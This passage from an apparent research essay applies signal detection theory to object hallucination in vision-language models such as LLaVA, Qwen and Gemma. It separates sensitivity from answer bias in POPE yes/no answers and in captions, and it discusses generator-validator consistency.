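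Some affirmed hallucinations are probably misperceptions. If the model takes a fold of cloth for a handbag, its "Yes" does show what it perceives, and the perception is wrong. But misperception is a poor explanation for LLaVA-1.3's answers, because its captions left out nearly all the absent objects that it affirmed and so must have used information missing from those answers. In newer models too, hidden states partly distinguish affirmed hallucinations from real objects, so the answers leave out some of the information the models have.

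### The case for the caption

Kaul and colleagues gave every model the same instruction for every image, "Describe this image in detail". They call such prompts concept-neutral because they name no object. "Is there a traffic light in this image?" is more like a leading question because it names one. If a model mentions a traffic light without being asked about one, the idea must have come from the image or from the model's own text. Kaul and colleagues used this distinction to separate two kinds of hallucination, but it also gives a reason to think that captions test perception more fairly.

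On this view, absent objects should turn up less often in captions than in "Yes" answers. Kaul and colleagues found this in their tests, by a wide margin for LLaVA-1.3 and a much smaller one for LLaVA-1.5. But this is weak support, because the captions also left out many real objects, and a reply that mentions fewer objects will contain fewer errors however poor the model's vision is.

The captioning prompt is also neutral only at the start, because the caption's own words then suggest further objects, though usually not strongly enough to change a yes/no answer. The argument for captions is strongest for the first few objects mentioned, which are the most reliable but also tend to be the easiest to see.

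A more basic problem is that a caption can mention something without asserting that it is present, as with the customers in the fruit-shop description. A request for detail can also invite elaboration, because it may call for more than the model recognised. A model trained on long, fluent descriptions may then add things that suit the scene, as it would in a story. Such a caption shows what the model associates with that kind of picture.

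### Evidence and thresholds

Psychologists face a similar problem when they ask people whether they saw an object in a faint or very brief image. Someone who says "no" may have seen nothing, or may have had a weak impression but been unwilling to say "yes". *Invisible stimuli, implicit thresholds* (2013) explains how signal detection theory separates these cases. In this theory, every image produces some amount of evidence on a continuous scale, rather than a distinct state of detecting or not detecting. The observer says "yes" when the evidence passes a threshold, called the criterion. Errors occur because the evidence sometimes passes the criterion when the object is absent, or falls short when it is present.

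Applied to a vision-language model, the theory implies that each reply depends on both the visual evidence and a threshold for affirming or mentioning an object, so neither reply directly shows what the model perceives.

The usual version, which *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) writes out for a memory test, assumes that the evidence follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The curve centres on d′/2 for objects that are present and on −d′/2 for absent ones. The chances of a "Yes" are then

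P("Yes" | present) = Φ(d′/2 − c)

P("Yes" | absent) = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, so it measures how well the evidence separates present from absent objects. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. A negative c means that the model says "Yes" readily, and a positive c means that it needs more evidence.

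Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, apply the theory to language models that have to decide whether to use a tool. Solving the two equations gives the formulas that they use:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

For presence questions, the hit rate H is the share of present objects for which the model answers "yes", and the false-alarm rate F is the share of absent objects for which it answers "yes". The function z is the inverse of Φ, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1.

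On POPE, LLaVA-1.3 answered yes for 98.4% of the present objects (H) and about 71% of the absent ones (F). This gives z(H) = 2.14 and z(F) = 0.56, so d′ = 2.14 − 0.56 = 1.58 and c = −½ × (2.14 + 0.56) = −1.35. LLaVA-1.5 answered yes for 90.8% and about 20%, which gives z(H) = 1.33, z(F) = −0.84, d′ = 2.17 and c ≈ −0.25. The table also includes the versions that Kaul and colleagues retrained with lists of present and absent objects.

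| Model on POPE | "Yes" to present objects (%) | "Yes" to absent objects (%) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.3 | 98.4 | 71 | 1.6 | −1.35 |
| LLaVA-1.3, retrained | 82.5 | 17 | 1.9 | 0.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 90.8 | 20 | 2.2 | −0.25 |
| LLaVA-1.5, retrained | 83.7 | 10 | 2.3 | 0.2 |

LLaVA-1.5 is better than LLaVA-1.3 at telling present objects from absent ones, but most of the fall in false "Yes" answers comes from a change in the criterion for answering "Yes". If LLaVA-1.3 had kept its sensitivity and only moved its criterion to −0.25, it would have answered "Yes" for 29% of the absent objects and 85% of the present ones. The effect of the criterion is clearer in the retraining of LLaVA-1.5, which halved the false "Yes" answers. The change in criterion alone would have brought them down to about 11%.

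A yes bias can also hide a fair amount of sensitivity. On POPE's random questions, the original LLaVA was right only 54% of the time and MiniGPT-4 78%, yet d′ is about 1.5 for both. LLaVA answered "No" to only 139 of 3,000 questions, and just three of those answers were wrong. Its d′ is imprecise because it depends heavily on those three answers, but the two models are also close on the adversarial questions, at about 0.9 and 1.0. MultiModal-GPT answered "Yes" to every adversarial question, so its d′ can't be measured there, and those answers are no evidence of what it does or doesn't perceive.

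For the self-asking results, the same calculation gives a d′ of about 1.6 for Qwen2.5-VL and between 1.6 and 2.0 for Gemma 3, depending on how Long and colleagues rounded their percentages. Qwen2.5-VL denied more of its hallucinated objects than Gemma 3 did because Gemma 3 was more inclined to say "Yes".

### What the threshold depends on

The criterion, c, is measured relative to the questions in a test. InstructBLIP affirmed 93% to 94% of the present objects in all three versions of POPE, but its c was −0.29 on the random questions and −0.68 on the adversarial ones. The model's threshold could have stayed the same, because plausible absent objects produce more evidence than random ones. This raises the midpoint between the evidence for absent and present objects, which makes a fixed threshold look more lenient. Dong and colleagues make the same point about benchmarks for tool use, whose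 criteria are not measured from a common zero.

The criterion also includes any preference for a particular answer word. Dong and colleagues asked some of their questions in reverse, such as "Is using the tool a mistake?" A model that tends to answer "No" would look too cautious on the original questions and too willing on the reversed ones. In four of the 16 models they tested this way, this tendency explained most of the apparent caution. The other 12 were still cautious after it was accounted for. A similar check for images would ask both whether a photograph contains a clock and whether it is free of clocks. A model that merely favours "Yes" would say it to both.

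A "Yes" probability of 50% is also not a natural boundary between perceiving an object and not perceiving it. To refuse 35% of mentions, Wang and Lai needed a cut-off of 0.75 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.9999 for Qwen3-VL. With these cut-offs, an object with a P(yes) of 0.99 would pass in the first model and fail in the second, although both would answer "Yes". The order of a model's probabilities therefore contains information that its one-word answers lose, but the same probability does not indicate the same degree of doubt in different models.

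### Captions and answers on one scale

The formulas also apply to captions if a mention counts as a "Yes". Kaul and colleagues' figures for all 80 COCO categories, with the earlier assumptions about base rates, give these results:

| | LLaVA-1.3: d′ | LLaVA-1.3: c | LLaVA-1.5: d′ | LLaVA-1.5: c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions | 2.9 | 1.1 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| Yes/no answers | 2.5 | −1.1 | 3.1 | 0.5 |

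The two models' captions have almost the same criterion, while the criterion for answers changed a great deal.

If a model's captions and answers used the same evidence about each object and differed only in their thresholds, d′ would be the same for both. It differs in both models, but neither difference rules this out. LLaVA-1.3's captions seem more sensitive than its answers, but the same evidence could produce both results if the curve for present objects were about 18% wider than the curve for absent ones. Their equal width was only an assumption. LLaVA-1.5's answers seem more sensitive than its captions, but the captions probably omitted some objects because they were unimportant, which lowers the hit rate and therefore d′.

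This idea predicts that a change in the request or the training can move hits and false alarms together without changing d′. Several results fit this prediction. After Khayatan and colleagues' training, LLaVA-1.5 affirmed fewer plausible absent objects but also fewer present ones. Its d′ hardly changed, from 1.85 to 1.87, so the improvement on those questions came from a stricter criterion. Dong and colleagues moved the criterion deliberately by shifting a model's internal states towards acting, then training the original model to imitate the shifted copy. In four models, this changed the criterion but did not significantly change sensitivity.

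Showing a model its own caption made it affirm more hallucinated objects but hardly changed its answers about real ones. A looser threshold for answering yes could produce roughly this pattern by itself. If it raised the share of hallucinated objects affirmed from 40% to 48%, it would raise the share of real objects affirmed only from 95% to about 97%. AUROC also fell slightly in the same test, which suggests a slight loss of sensitivity as well.

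Some changes of wording affect sensitivity (d′) as well as the threshold. With Long and colleagues' stricter question, LLaVA-1.5's d′ fell from about 1.4 to 1.0, while Qwen3-VL's rose from about 1.7 to 2.0. If the captions were the same both times, the wording affected how well the answers reflected the evidence.

The theory also risks explaining too much, because a separate threshold for every request lets it fit any single contradiction, including the one about the clock. It has more trouble explaining a model that ranks the clock above the cup under one request and below it under another.

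### One belief or several

Frequent reversals of that kind would suggest that the model has separate tendencies to write one thing and answer another, rather than a single belief about the clock. Researchers have studied this possibility in more detail in text models. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*, report that ChatGPT answered "15" when asked for 7+8, but "False" when asked whether 7+8=15. They use the term "generator-validator consistency" for agreement between the answers a model generates and its judgments of those answers.

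Li, Shrivastava and colleagues point out that asking a model to approve its own answers is too easy a test, because a model that always approves would get a perfect score. So in some tasks they asked the model for wrong answers as well as right ones, and in others they had it choose between two options in random order. GPT-4 was consistent 76% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance. The POPE check of whether models affirm the objects in their captions has the same weakness, since a model that always says "Yes" would pass. A better version would have the model name some objects that are in the photograph and some that are not, and then ask it about all of them.

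A mismatch between a model's answers as generator and as validator does not necessarily mean that it has no underlying belief. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, show that a generator and a validator with identical beliefs should still give different probabilities. A model asked for an example of a noble gas has to divide its probability among seven correct answers, but when asked whether oganesson is a noble gas, it can say "Yes" with a probability near 1.

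Their analysis imagines an agent that is unsure which answers are valid. For each possible set of valid answers, it gives only answers from that set. Its overall chance of giving answer y works out as

p_G(y) = p_V(y) × s(y)

where p_V(y) is its confidence that y is valid, and s(y) is the average share of the probability that y gets when it is valid.

The same reasoning applies wherever a caption could name an object. Suppose a model has written "On the counter there is a" about a kitchen that has a cup but no microwave. It is 95% confident of the cup and 30% confident of the microwave. But descriptions of kitchens often mention microwaves and seldom mention cups, so s is 5% for the cup and 40% for the microwave:

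p_G(cup) = 0.95 × 0.05 = 4.75%

p_G(microwave) = 0.30 × 0.40 = 12%

A model that always picks the most likely word writes "microwave" if no other object scores higher. When asked about each object, it answers "Yes" for the cup and "No" for the microwave.

As in the earlier handbag example, the model contradicts itself without changing its beliefs. The low probability of "cup" and the higher probability of "microwave" did not reflect what the model believed. The language prior that Chen and colleagues describe enters through s.

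A careful human writer would leave out anything that is probably absent, but the imagined agent sometimes writes as if the less likely possibility were true. Real captions also name many objects, so the cup may still appear in a later sentence.

The analysis suggests a way to recover beliefs from what a model generates. Let p_G′(y) be the probability of giving y when someone asks for an incorrect answer. Then

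p_V(y) ÷ (1 − p_V(y)) = r × p_G(y) ÷ p_G′(y)

The factor r compares how readily the agent gives y when asked for a wrong answer, if it thinks y is wrong, with how readily it gives y when asked for a right answer, if it thinks y is right. Rodriguez and colleagues assume that r is about 1. If a model outputs "oganesson" with a probability of 0.1% when asked for a noble gas, and 0.001% when asked for something that isn't one, the implied odds that oganesson is a noble gas are 100 to 1. A version that takes less compute instead divides the first probability by the probability of the answer when no question is asked.

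These corrections removed part of the apparent inconsistency. When Gemma 2 9B gave examples of categories such as types of fruit, the first correction raised the correlation between its generator and validator scores from 0.32 to 0.48. On a test of following instructions, the second correction, which takes less computation, raised it from 0.16 to 0.44. On a coding test with a larger model, however, the first raised it only from 0.34 to 0.39, and the second lowered it to 0.22. Much disagreement remained, which could reflect either imperfect corrections or inconsistent beliefs. Rodriguez and colleagues say that language models lack an internally consistent belief about the answers to a problem, but they state this as a limit of their theory and do not test it.

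*The Future of Facts* (2026) finds that text models are robustly better at verifying facts than generating them, but only within a certain range of exposure to those facts in training. It also cites work in which generation did better on a different kind of task. The advantage of yes/no answers over captions may likewise vary with how often a vision-language model saw an object in training.

If a vision-language model's replies had no shared belief behind them, P(yes) should depend heavily on the surrounding text, and the order of objects should change from one request to the next. The evidence from images is mostly against a strong version of this idea. In Wang and Lai's test, the model kept most of its denials when the earlier caption was in view, and AUROC barely fell. The effects of wording in Long and colleagues' study are still compatible with a weaker version.

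AUROC cannot answer this question, because two rankings can separate real from hallucinated objects equally well and still disagree about many individual objects. A more direct test would rank the same objects by P(yes) and by their probability in a caption, then measure how closely the two rankings agree. The caption probability would be corrected for how likely each word is without the image.
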